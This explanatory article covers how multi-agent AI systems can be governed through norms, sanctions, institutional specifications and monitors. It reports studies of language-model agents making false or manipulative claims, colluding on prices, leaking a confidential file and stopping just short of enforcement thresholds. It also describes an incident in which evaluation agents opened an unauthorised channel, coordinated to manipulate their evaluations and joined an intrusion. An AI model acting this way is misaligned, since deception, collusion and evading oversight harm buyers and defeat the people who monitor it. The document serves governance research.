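# Norms, sanctions and institutions for holding artificial agents accountable

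## What norms, institutions and accountability mean for artificial agents

An artificial agent is a software system or robot that pursues goals by choosing its own actions in a setting it shares with others. In a language-model agent, a large language model of the kind behind today's chatbots makes those choices. Companies and individuals run such agents to trade, post, negotiate and share resources. Whoever runs an agent to act on their behalf is its operator. Most efforts to make agents behave well focus on their training and instructions. Another approach, older than language models, governs agents from outside, with public rules, monitors, penalties and procedures like those societies use to govern people and firms.

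Suppose every merchant in an online electronics marketplace uses a language-model agent to write product listings and tells it to sell as much as possible. One agent's listing claims that a pair of headphones has twenty hours of battery life when it has twelve. Sales rise, and the merchant, who looks only at sales, keeps the settings that produced them. Rival merchants lose customers until their agents exaggerate too. Buyers can no longer trust the listings, and the one merchant whose listings are still honest is losing money. Yet no merchant asked for a lie, and each would say that its agent works as intended.

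The headphones are invented, but the mechanism has some experimental support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for real electronics products. Simulated customers, played by another language model, chose between pairs of pitches, and El and Zou trained the seller models on the winning pitches. After one variant of this training, the Llama model won about 56% of its contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, despite instructions to stay truthful. Both effects were small. The results for the other model, Qwen, support the mechanism less clearly, because under a simpler form of training its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% while its sales hardly changed.

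Stronger models need no special training to send false or manipulative messages. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 leading models that ran rival vending-machine businesses through 20 simulated one-year contests. Their instructions were to make a profit and did not mention honest or dishonest conduct. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent one another, 12.6% contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude, and about two-thirds of those were plain false claims. The emails went to competitors, so they are only indirect evidence of what an agent would tell a customer. Nor do they establish intent, though a careless false claim harms the person who relies on it as much as a deliberate one. The main classifier found no explicit plan to deceive in any of the 131 false-claim emails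 that came with a summary of the agent's reasoning, but such summaries can omit a lot.

### Norms, sanctions and institutions

A norm is a shared standard for what members of a group must, may or must not do in given circumstances. *Norm violation in online communities* (2020), a study of comments on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, gives tipping in a restaurant as an example of an obligation and not littering in a park as an example of a prohibition. A permission covers what members are free to do, usually without sanction. On the marketplace, sellers might be obliged to give the manufacturer's battery figure, prohibited from inventing customer reviews, and permitted to undercut each other on price.

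A sanction is a consequence attached to breaking or keeping a norm. In this field, the term covers credits for good conduct as well as fines, warnings and suspensions. An institution is a set of roles and norms together with the procedures for applying, enforcing and changing them. A page of marketplace rules becomes part of an institution when somebody has the job of checking listings, somebody else decides disputed cases, and there is a known way to amend bad rules.

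Designers can make a norm effective in two ways. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible. For example, the listing form copies the battery figure from the manufacturer's data sheet and gives the agent no field in which to type another. Enforcement leaves the action possible but attaches a consequence to it. In the same case, the agent can type any figure, but a monitor compares the text with the data sheet, and the seller is suspended for a week if the figure is false. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) uses "enforcement" more broadly to cover both, calling the first "regimented" and the second "regulated".

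Regimentation doesn't depend on anyone detecting violations, but it reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points out. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. For example, a form can lock a number but can't stop someone from entering a misleading adjective. Regimentation also leaves no room for justified exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the standard example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. Regimentation is also limited where agents control physical equipment. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, notes that a system can refuse a heating command that would break a rule about room temperature, but the room may still drift past its limit because its temperature also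 depends on other things. Enforcement avoids most of these problems, but it only discourages violations, and only to the extent that somebody detects them.

### Accountability as a relation

Suppose the monitor flags the headphone listing. Someone should have to explain the figure to someone else before anyone suspends the seller. The usual definition of accountability comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), writing about European Union officials and agencies in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can question and judge the actor. The actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a boss. Bovens, Schillemans and Goodin (2014), in *Public Accountability*, found much the same core in many competing definitions across half a dozen disciplines.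 The agreement is limited, since only about 40 percent of recent papers on the subject used a formal definition compatible with that core.

The accountability relation has three phases. In the information phase, the seller's side gives the marketplace's review panel the listing, its earlier versions and the source of the twenty-hour figure, which requires the agent to have kept usable records. In the debate phase, the panel asks questions, such as why the listing says twenty hours when the manufacturer's sheet says twelve, and whether the operator had seen the listing. In the judgement phase, the panel accepts or rejects the explanation, and a rejection may lead to a correction order or a suspension.

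Scholars have disputed whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them, because without the possibility of a consequence the actor is merely volunteering information. The possibility is enough, so a panel that clears every seller for a year still holds them to account, provided it could have ruled against them. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, and their findings take effect through a parliament that can put pressure on a minister.

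Accountability is easily confused with several related ideas. When people praise a company as "accountable", they mean that it is decent and open. Bovens and colleagues separate this virtue from the mechanism by which a forum calls an actor to account. A seller agent may be honest without answering to any forum, or dishonest even though it is subject to a mechanism that works well. Responsibility concerns who caused an outcome or was in charge of it, and it can exist even if nobody asks for an explanation. Liability is the legal duty to bear the cost of harm, which an insurer can discharge by paying.

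Transparency causes the most trouble because people often offer it as a substitute for accountability. Publishing every listing and every model instruction would make the marketplace transparent, but nobody would be responsible for reading them. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, calls the duty to give answers "soft" accountability and reserves "hard" accountability for answers plus the possibility of sanctions. In his example of American farm subsidies, the data were nominally public, a watchdog spent heavily to make them usable, and the press coverage was impressive, yet government payments to large agribusinesses rose. Fox observes that exposure works through shame, and the shameless may not be vulnerable to it. This applies with some force to software, because a language-model agent can explain and apologise for every false listing with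 almost no effort, and an operator who profits from the listings has every reason to let this continue.

Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, thinks the fixation on the opacity of algorithms has crowded out harder questions about who the actors and forums are and what norms bind them. Johnson treats accountability as a social practice, which needs some shared belief that an explanation is owed. Without that belief, demands for an explanation can fail. For example, a chemical company may refuse to tell a citizens' group what it releases into the local water, saying that no law requires it to. In Johnson's view, such a refusal does not prove that accountability is absent, since repeated public demands are one way the obligation comes to exist. Accountability for artificial agents is at about that stage. It is still largely unsettled whether a buyer misled by a seller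 agent may demand an explanation, and whether the agent, its operator or the company that built the model should give it.

### From traffic laws for robots to language-model agents

The idea of governing artificial agents by public rules goes back at least to the early 1990s, when researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed that such robots follow shared "social laws" to avoid collisions. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, for example, none will collide head-on. They preferred this to having one programmer control all the robots or having the robots negotiate every encounter. Much of the paper concerns how much freedom a law should leave the robots. Its first traffic law sends them all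 along one fixed, snaking route through a grid, which is safe but very slow, since a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach the next square. A second law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, sets one-way lanes and priority rules and lets each robot plan a nearly optimal path.

All of this assumed that each programmer would keep the laws and could count on the others to keep them too. Tennenholtz (1998) soon pointed out that when different designers build the agents, keeping a given law may be irrational for some of them. For example, a seller may gain a great deal by exaggerating while everyone else is honest, whereas a robot gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else keeps right.

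Research on normative multi-agent systems deals with norms that agents can break, and by 2005 the field had its own symposium, recorded in AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). Researchers represented obligations and prohibitions as explicit data that a running system could check. The engineering counterpart was the electronic institution, which Ghoroghi describes as a machine-readable specification of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions. For a long time, few people outside the field needed electronic institutions. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno (2026) concede that multi-agent research produced few systems of practical value and had its greatest success indirectly, in simulations of social and economic life.

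Language-model agents changed that, because companies now had autonomous programs handling contracts and supply chains and had to decide what those programs were allowed to do. El and Zou ended their 2025 study by calling for stronger governance and better-designed incentives. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a "governance graph", a public data structure that lists the standings an agent can have, such as active or suspended, and the permitted moves between them. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) wants institutional design to become an experimental science in which matched populations of agents are given different rules. The revival has been quick, but it has made limited use of earlier work. Boer and Sileno find surprisingly little of the older research in present-day agent systems, and Ghoroghi complains that the newer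 frameworks lack its theorems, including proofs that certain combinations of goals are impossible.

### Testing the model inside its institution

The revival rests on the claim that agents can do damage together even if each passes inspection alone. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes this case using commons, which are resources that many parties draw on and any of them can exhaust. Agents that share tools, budgets or decision rights can free-ride, over-extract or punish one another in escalating rounds, and methods that train a model to respond well to a human user were not designed to prevent this. The paper therefore proposes that researchers evaluate the "model-in-institution", varying the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement and the means of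 repair along with the model.

Prices illustrate this claim better than the headphones do. Anyone can see a false battery figure in a single listing, and training the model to be more honest seems enough to prevent it. Suppose instead that every seller agent tracks its rivals' prices and accounts for the fact that each price cut leads to another. Prices settle at a high level and buyers overpay, though no listing is false and an inspector examining any one agent would find a sensible pricing policy. Pierucci and colleagues call this "agentic alignment drift" and argue that audits of single agents cannot detect it.

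In the vending-machine contests, recently receiving a deceptive or otherwise misaligned email from a rival was associated with 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. A model's commercial ability did not predict its rate of misconduct. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment in which models had to route a confidential file and could profit by passing it to an outside organisation without approval. With no institution in place, they broke the restriction in 46 of 384 episodes, or 12%. In the same scenarios, the same models never broke it when they had a detailed written rule or when a software guard checked each transfer against the file's original permissions. The result shows that surroundings alter conduct, but one model made all the choices in each episode, so the experiment did not test what happens when several agents respond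 to each other.

The ICML paper separates the sanction from the functions that make it interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, and it explicitly does not call for more punishment. A marketplace that suspends a seller without naming the rule or offering a way to be reinstated has imposed a sanction, but it has given the seller's operator very little to correct.

Institutions also fail, most readily when their members are badly motivated. Törnberg, who favours institutions, describes three ways this happens. Evaluators fall under the influence of those they evaluate, strong incentives lead to superficial compliance, and informal practices develop that have little to do with the formal rules. He opens with a case from July 2026, in which some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged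 more than 70,000 messages and files. They developed conventions and a division of labour of their own, and organised efforts to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The objection defeats any claim that good institutions make good training unnecessary, but Ghoroghi regards the two as complements, remarking that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone". Institutions can reduce how much good character is needed. The marketplace survives a few dishonest sellers if the monitor and the review panel do their work, but not if they join in the dishonesty, which is a real risk when sellers, monitor and panel all run on copies of one model with the same blind spots. Sanctions work only to the extent that agents value what the institution controls. Suspension deters a seller agent if its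 choices depend on staying listed, or if its operator cares about the lost sales and cannot register again under a new name. A technical block works without such a motive, but someone must first describe the forbidden conduct precisely enough for a machine to recognise it.

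## Writing the rules in a form that machines can apply

A marketplace might start with the rule "Sellers must not mislead buyers." A human moderator can apply it, but an ordinary program cannot, because the rule doesn't specify who counts as a seller, which statements mislead, when the ban applies or what happens to a seller who ignores it. An institutional specification explicitly defines all of an institution's roles, norms, procedures and sanctions, often in machine-readable form. To write one, a designer breaks each rule into parts, links the parts to things a program can observe, and decides which events have official effect.

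### The parts of a rule

Designers of institutions for AI agents have adopted a method from the study of human institutions for dividing a rule into components. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom proposed a syntax with five components, usually abbreviated to ADICO. The attribute identifies whom the statement governs. The deontic is the "must", "must not" or "may". The aim is the action or outcome, the condition specifies when and where the statement applies, and the "or else" gives the consequence of a breach. A statement with all five components is a rule. A statement without the "or else" is a norm, and one that also lacks the deontic is a shared strategy, which only describes what people in that position do. Research on artificial agents often uses "norm" more loosely, for standards with or without a sanction. Later versions of the grammar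 add a sixth component, the object of the action.

Applied to battery life, the marketplace's norm against deceptive claims comes out like this:

| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Attribute | Any agent registered as a seller |
| Deontic | must not |
| Aim | publish |
| Object | a battery-life figure higher than the one on the manufacturer's data sheet |
| Condition | while the listing is open to buyers and a data sheet for that model exists |
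| Or else | the marketplace must suspend the seller for seven days |

The encoding is much narrower than the original sentence. It covers one feature of one kind of product and reduces "mislead" to a comparison of two numbers. The marketplace would need many more entries, for prices, warranties and reviews, and would still have to decide how to handle claims that can't be checked against a data sheet.

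The last row tells somebody to do something, so it has the form of a statement itself, and the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) treats the "or else" as a nested statement with its own components. The marketplace may fail to suspend the seller, and the programming language in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* can express what happens then. One short sample program gives an agent called Alice three seconds to bring about a certain state of affairs. If Alice misses the deadline, a sanction rule creates a fine, and another norm gives an agent called Bob two seconds to apply it. If Bob also fails, a further sanction rule calls for Bob's removal from the system, but the program obliges nobody to carry it out. Every such chain has to stop somewhere, and at that point the designer relies on software or a person to act without the threat of a further sanction.

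The grammar began as an aid to analysis. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code legislation with it, using two pieces of American law, and reported practical difficulties in applying it. A program needs some way to handle an ambiguous clause, which an analyst can simply note before moving on.

### One institution for different robots and people

The encoded norm still refers to sellers and listings in general. Something has to connect those words to particular agents and files. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, keep the two levels strictly apart. They define an institution as a tuple, which is an ordered list of ingredients:

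I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

*Arts* is a set of artifacts, or kinds of object, and *Acts* is a set of actions. A norm applies a qualifier, such as "must" or "before", to one or more triples, each made up of a role, an action and an artifact (or another role). In the example trading institution, one norm is must(Buyer, Pay, PayForm), and another requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods. Another kind of norm limits how many agents can hold each role, and this institution allows one buyer and one seller.

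The tuple doesn't refer to any particular robot, person or coin, so a separate "grounding" maps agents to roles, institutional actions to physical behaviours, and artifacts to objects. In the trading example, a small humanoid robot called Nao is the buyer and a woman called Sally is the seller. Paying is mapped to the behaviour of giving, the form of payment to cash, and the goods to a battery. The grounding is admissible if every agent with a duty can perform it with at least one suitable behaviour and object, and the number of agents in each role is within that role's limits.

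Once the grounding is in place, a program can judge a recorded sequence of events. Tomic and colleagues compare two stories in which Nao hands Sally cash, and Sally then either hands over the battery or hands the cash back. The physical movements are the same, but only the first story is a trade, because the grounding does not list cash among the goods.

The researchers also tested the scheme with real robots in a children's game. A runner visits letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while a catcher chases the runner. Two robots played first. The researchers then let a child take over as runner by changing the mapping from agents to roles, without changing the institution. The robot that played catcher could follow another player but could not drive to a chosen spot, so a grounding that made it the runner would have been inadmissible. An online marketplace could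 similarly use one set of trading rules for human sellers, language-model agents and any mixture of them.

### What counts as a binding offer

Grounding also gives ordinary events an official meaning. The philosopher John Searle expressed this as the rule "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money, and putting a slip in a box counts as voting. The grammar also covers such rules. *IG Parser* (2025), a description of software for encoding institutional statements, separates regulative statements, which govern what actors do, from constitutive ones, which define the actors, actions and statuses used in the other statements.

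Suppose a seller agent sends the message "200 units at 40 euros each". Under the marketplace's rules, this message might count as a binding offer if the sender holds the seller role, is in good standing and uses the offers channel during an open trading session. The same words from a suspended seller, or in a chat window, would not be binding. An agent cannot really break a constitutive rule like this, because a message that does not meet the terms creates no offer, and so there is nothing to punish.

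An agent whose message does meet the terms has an institutional power. Boer and Sileno take the idea from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 described a power as the ability to alter legal relations deliberately, for example by transferring ownership. An agent can have a power without having permission to use it. A merchant might forbid its agent to sell below 50 euros, but if the marketplace treats the agent's message as a binding offer, the agent can still commit the merchant to selling at 40. A specification that lists only what agents must and may do cannot express this power, which the merchant would want to know about before deploying the agent.

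Institutions also need powers of their own. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified system for allocating donated organs. A hospital looking for an organ asks other hospitals, receives offers and confirms one. It must not accept an offer if it has already received a better match, and it needs a certificate from the allocating body to confirm any offer. The body gains the power to revoke that certificate when the hospital registers, and the power takes effect if the hospital breaks the best-match norm. Revoking the certificate is a sanction that removes the hospital's power to confirm offers, so any acceptance it then sends has no effect.

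### Electronic institutions: ISLANDER and AMELI

In the early 2000s a research group in Barcelona built tools to specify and run whole institutions of this kind for software agents written by strangers. *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, describes ISLANDER, a graphical editor in which the designer draws the rules. The designer first defines a shared vocabulary and the roles, some of which are reserved for the institution's own staff agents.

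The designer then draws scenes, which are structured conversations. Each scene is a graph whose nodes are stages of the conversation and whose arrows show which message can come next, from whom and to whom. An arrow can carry a constraint, such as the English auction rule that each bid must exceed the last. A larger map shows how agents in each role may move between scenes. In the group's main example, traders enter a meeting room, where a staff agent matches them by the goods they want, and then move to a trading room as buyers or sellers. Further rules create duties that outlast a single exchange, such as the duty to pay after accepting an offer.

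*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presented the companion software, which reads the finished specification and runs it. Outside agents communicate with each other only through "governors". Each agent has its own governor, a program that relays its messages and tells it when the institution rejects one. In one recorded run, a buyer called BIGWire tried to submit a demand for zero units at 18 euros. The program managing the scene found that this violated a constraint, and the governor told BIGWire that the action had failed. Governors also keep a list of each agent's outstanding duties and remove a payment once the agent has made it.

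Because the governors and managers handle all control, AMELI needs no information about how an agent works internally. An agent written in any programming language can take part if it can open a communication channel. The institution's operator can change the rules by loading a new specification file, without reprogramming AMELI.

This arrangement is regimentation applied to messages. A governor can refuse a bid in the wrong format or at the wrong moment, but it would pass a false battery figure entered in the correct field at the correct stage. The original organ-allocation system ran on ISLANDER, and its governors prevented breaches. Charpenay and colleagues instead assume that hospitals can break the norms, for instance by giving false information to improve their chances, so their version needs the power to revoke certificates.

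### The governance graph and its manifest

The governance graph that Pierucci and colleagues proposed for language-model agents applies these ideas to an agent's standing instead of its conversation. The graph is G = (Q, E, δ), where Q is the set of standings, E is the set of permitted moves, or edges, and δ is a function that determines an agent's next standing from its current standing and an observed signal. Each edge includes details such as its trigger, the size and duration of any sanction, and a waiting period before the same move can happen again.

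The graph is part of a manifest, a public file that contains the institution's rules. When Pierucci and colleagues tried the design on simulated firms, the manifest was a JSON file, a common text format for structured data. It also contained the numerical settings, a small program linking evidence to edges, and instructions for timing and for the notices that agents receive. The designers wrote each norm in the six-part grammar and gave it a permanent identifier. The edge that implements the norm's "or else" has the same identifier, so an auditor can trace a penalty back to that norm.

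The battery-life norm shows how these parts would work together. Its seven-day suspension becomes an edge from "active" to "suspended", and another edge leads back a week later. A monitoring program called the Oracle compares the listing with the data sheet, finds that the listing gives twenty hours and the data sheet twelve, and opens a case under the norm's identifier. The manifest's program looks up the seller's standing and requests the suspension edge. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest contains this edge, that the seller is in the state where the edge starts, and that any waiting period is over. It then suspends the seller and adds the case and the evidence to a log whose existing entries cannot be changed. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the manifest, which identifies the version of the rules that applied.

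Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that their work draws on electronic institutions, but it is new in applying the rules to language models. Each simulated firm was a language model, and every round its prompt included a plain-English notice of its standing, its penalties and how to regain good standing. The notices named the monitored categories, such as market concentration, but not the numerical thresholds. A designer therefore has to keep two versions of the rules consistent, one for the enforcing software and one for the agents.

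Pierucci and colleagues use the grammar to explain why they want the graph. A prohibition in an agent's instructions has no enforced sanction (the "or else"), so in Crawford and Ostrom's terms it is only a norm, and an agent under pressure to profit may override it. The graph turns the prohibition into a rule. A prompt can state a fine as easily as a manifest can, but only the manifest is backed by a program that imposes it.

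### What formal checking can establish

Designers can check a specification written in a formal language for certain mistakes before any agent joins. ISLANDER checks that every element the specification refers to exists, that no agent can get stuck, and that every scene has a route to the exit. Within each scene, it looks for stages that no conversation can reach and stages from which no conversation can finish. It also checks that agents can fulfil the norms, but only in the sense that they can reach the scenes where they would have to send the required messages. For example, it checks that a buyer who must pay can reach the scene where payment happens, but not that the buyer has the money.

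Conflicting duties require a different method. Tomic and colleagues translate norms into constraints on what happens and when, then pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying all the constraints at once. If they also feed in a record of events, the solver finds a solution if and only if the record complies with every norm. The same method can reveal contradictions between norms. Suppose one norm requires payment before delivery, another requires delivery before payment, and the buyer must both pay and take delivery. No sequence of events satisfies all of these, so the constraints have no solution. The general search is far too large to be practical, but the researchers make it manageable by assuming that each property of the world stays constant for a stretch of time and then changes.

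Governance graphs are small enough for much simpler checks. If a designer adds a "banned" standing but forgets to draw an edge into it, an ordinary graph search will show that no agent can reach it. If the designer forgets the edge out of "suspended", the same search will show that agents can never leave it, even though the suspension is meant to last seven days. Pierucci and colleagues leave formal verification of manifests to future work, including proofs that a recovery path always exists. They also want designers to test for loopholes such as cycles that let an agent offend and recover without losing anything.

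All of these checks compare the specification with itself or with a record of events, so they cannot show whether it captures what its makers wanted. Two consistent norms may both be foolish, and an institution whose graph has no dead ends may still suspend the wrong sellers. Arcos and colleagues therefore recommend a second round of testing, in which designers simulate the institution with different populations of agents and revise the rules if the results surprise them.

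### Where specifications break

Vague terms are the most familiar problem. The simulated firms had to avoid "durable market division", among other things, and the institution needed numbers to measure it. One of its measures was a standard concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms split a market equally and 1 when one firm has all of it. The manifest withheld relief from penalties while the index was above 0.65, which in a two-firm market means that the larger firm had more than about 77% of sales. The program needs an exact cutoff, even though a market is hardly less healthy at 78% than at 77%, and a capable agent may learn to stop just short of it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming.

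A precise threshold can still measure the wrong thing. The core norm in the same experiment required each firm to choose its quantities independently. Market data do not show this directly, so the Oracle looked for signs of coordination, such as synchronised changes, high concentration and firms that specialised in one product. But a firm may independently specialise in a product because it is cheaper for it to make, and two firms may coordinate while keeping their output balanced. The designers based the thresholds on what independent, profit-seeking firms would do, which makes such firms less likely to be flagged by mistake but cannot eliminate both kinds of error. This is a failure of grounding, because the specification counts these signs as coordination even though either can occur without the other.

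That norm is also encoded oddly. Its condition field reads "Oracle detects collusion evidence in public market artifacts", but in the grammar the condition determines when a duty applies. Taken literally, a firm has to act independently only after the Oracle has found evidence that it did not, and undetected collusion does not breach the norm. The software behaves sensibly because it treats the field as a trigger for enforcement, but a specification meant to serve as a public contract should keep the duty separate from the evidence of its breach.

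Exceptions and gaps are harder to find than vague words, because nothing on the page draws attention to them. In the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, a statement with no stated condition applies "under all conditions" by default, so a designer who forgets a condition has written a universal rule. In Charpenay and colleagues' encoding of the best-match norm for organs, for example, a hospital that has received one offer must never confirm another with a lower match quality, even if the better offer has since fallen through. Organs stay viable only briefly, so a hospital that takes the second-best organ because the best has spoiled would be in breach and could lose its certificate. The norm is a deliberately simple illustration, but a real one could easily have the same gap.

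Designers can write in the exceptions that they foresee. In the program with Alice and Bob, the fine applies only if the system has no record that Alice is in an emergency. The exception is part of the sanction rule, so Alice escapes the fine but has still failed in the duty. How well the exception works depends on who can record an emergency. If agents can record their own, they can lie to avoid the fine, but if only a slow official can, the record may come too late to protect anyone.

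Boer and Sileno doubt that rules can ever be drafted well enough for machines to apply them in every case. They argue that engineers usually design for typical cases, while a legal system is organised around the exceptional case in which somebody complains. Because institutions exist partly to deal with what their designers could not anticipate, interpretation after the event "cannot be compiled away". Anyone who automates a decision therefore has to provide a way for challenges to reach someone with the power to change it.

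### Leaving the rules in ordinary language

Language models could make most of this labour unnecessary. A model can read "Sellers must not mislead buyers" and apply it directly. It can flag a misleading adjective that a comparison with a data sheet would miss, and recognise that a spoiled organ changes the case even though nobody wrote down that exception. Some of ISLANDER's formality was needed because its designers had no such interpreter.

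There is some evidence that agents can follow written rules. In Abdullah X's experiment with the confidential file, a detailed written rule was enough to stop the models passing the file on. But in the simulated markets, a prose ban on collusion competed with an instruction to maximise profit and made no reliable difference. Both experiments tested whether agents obeyed a rule that bound them, not how consistently a model would apply the word "misleading" when judging other agents' listings.

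That consistency matters because predictability is the main benefit of a formal specification. The Oracle in the market experiment makes no calls to a language model, so the same market history always produces the same cases, and an auditor can replay them. A model acting as judge may reach different verdicts on two wordings of the same claim. A merchant who wants to know in advance whether "all-day battery" is acceptable can look up a threshold in a formal rule, but can only guess at a model's verdict or pay to test it. Boer and Sileno note that turning an opaque learned model into explicit rules is an unsolved problem, so nobody can simply extract the standard the model is using. Undefined terms also limit formal checks. A solver can find a contradiction between two deadlines, but it cannot check a rule against "mislead" until somebody defines the term.

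Designers can combine methods within one institution. The marketplace could check battery figures against the data sheet and use a language model to judge adjectives, but the model's verdict would only open a case. The published graph would still determine what can happen to the seller next, so an odd verdict could lead to a warning but not to a punishment outside the graph. The manifest should then list the model's version and instructions alongside the numerical thresholds, because switching to a different model would turn some acceptable listings into breaches even if the wording of the rule stayed the same.

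## Detecting violations and resisting false reports

A marketplace can enforce a rule only against the sellers it catches breaking it. Comparing battery figures with data sheets is easy, but many norms concern conduct that the marketplace can only partly observe, such as private messages between sellers. Asking sellers to report one another helps the marketplace learn about more of this conduct, but it also lets sellers use false reports to get rid of competitors.

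### What a monitor can rule out

A monitor takes in observations and puts out a verdict. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give this a precise form. They call a complete history of the system a run, and they treat a norm as the set of runs that comply with it. If R is the set of all possible runs, a monitor is a function

m : R → P(R)

where P(R) is the collection of all subsets of R. When run r takes place, m(r) contains every run that might have taken place, as far as the monitor can tell. If all the runs in m(r) break the norm, the monitor reports a violation, and if they all comply, it reports compliance. If some comply and others don't, the monitor can't decide, a result that Bulling and colleagues call "indifference".

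A monitor can accuse an agent that complied (a false positive) or miss a violation (a false negative). Bulling and colleagues use these labels the other way round. A monitor is sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every violation. Completeness is much harder to achieve than soundness. Any monitor that always keeps the true run in m(r) is sound, because it reports a violation only when every run in that set violates the norm.

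Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must never be in the stretch together. A monitor that checks only whether the car from the left gets through first never makes a false accusation, because that car can get through first only by breaking a rule. But if both cars enter together and leave together, the monitor can't distinguish this from a lawful crossing. Bulling and colleagues show that three other monitors, each checking for one particular pair of movements, also miss violations individually but catch them all when combined. Combining monitors helps because a sequence of movements remains possible only if none of them rules it out.

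*Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, by Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, studies where to put monitors when the budget is limited. Sometimes no affordable set of monitors is enough. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) give the example of a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 and the camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. The camera can't distinguish a car at 70, which is breaking the limit, from a car at 60, so nobody can enforce the limit with that camera.

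They solve this by weakening the norm just enough that the monitor can check it perfectly, so that as few violations as possible go unpunished. In this example, the enforceable norm bans only speeds above 70. No driver is fined unfairly, but drivers who break the original norm by going 70 are not fined either. The researchers want agents to know which norms are actually enforced so that they can decide rationally whether to comply. An agent that knows the enforced limit and wants to get home quickly will drive at 70.

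A norm can't always be weakened to fit what a monitor can observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* gives the example of a marketplace such as eBay, which can't change trading law. The paper proposes reconstructing the missing actions from the observed ones. In its example, three robots serve six offices, no robot may enter an occupied office, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. One robot starts in office E, and a camera films it leaving office A on its second move. Its first move must have taken it from E to A through an unwatched corridor. Another robot was in A at the time, so the first robot broke the rule. This inference works because the monitor has the robots' starting positions and a list of possible moves. A marketplace has far less information about language-model agents, which can write almost anything to anyone.

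### Why most accusations can be wrong

The speed camera never flags an innocent driver, because the weakened norm covers only what the camera can establish. A language model that judges whether advertisements are misleading can flag a compliant one. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) measured the errors of one such judge, a cheap model that checked 896 simulated marketing agents for breaches of advertising rules. The verdicts of a more expensive model served as the reference. The cheap judge flagged 258 of the 341 violators (76%) and 17 of the 555 compliant agents (3%), so about 94% of its flags were correct.

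That figure depends on how common violators are, and in this sample they made up 38% of the agents. Suppose a marketplace uses the same judge on 10,000 sellers, of whom only 1% break the rules:

| | Violators | Compliant sellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76 | 303 | 379 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 9,597 | 9,621 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge is no less accurate than before, but 80% of the sellers it flags have done nothing wrong. There are so many compliant sellers that a 3% error rate produces far more false accusations than there are violators to catch. In general, if p is the share of violators, t the share of violators that the judge flags, and f the share of compliant sellers that it flags, then

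P(violator, given a flag) = t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p))

A flag from this judge is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 4% of sellers are violators. In Ye and Steinhardt's chatbot environment, the same judge flagged 80% of violators and 18% of compliant agents. At those rates, if 1% of agents were violators, about 96% of flagged agents would be compliant.

A second check can remove most of the false accusations. If another judge with the same error rates reviews the 379 flagged sellers, and its errors are independent of the first judge's, about 57 violators and 9 compliant sellers remain flagged. Most of the remaining accusations are then correct, but the marketplace misses 43 violators instead of 24. If the second judge is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, all 379 sellers remain flagged.

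Frequent checking makes false accusations more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest seller, and the errors are independent, an honest seller with 100 listings, each checked once, has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. This is another reason to use a model's flag to open a case but not to decide it.

### Paying agents to monitor one another

A large marketplace may not be able to afford to check every listing itself. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme in which the agents check each other at no cost to the system. A fee for using the service funds the checking. The scheme doesn't rely on fines for this money because an agent that owes a fine may leave and return under another name.

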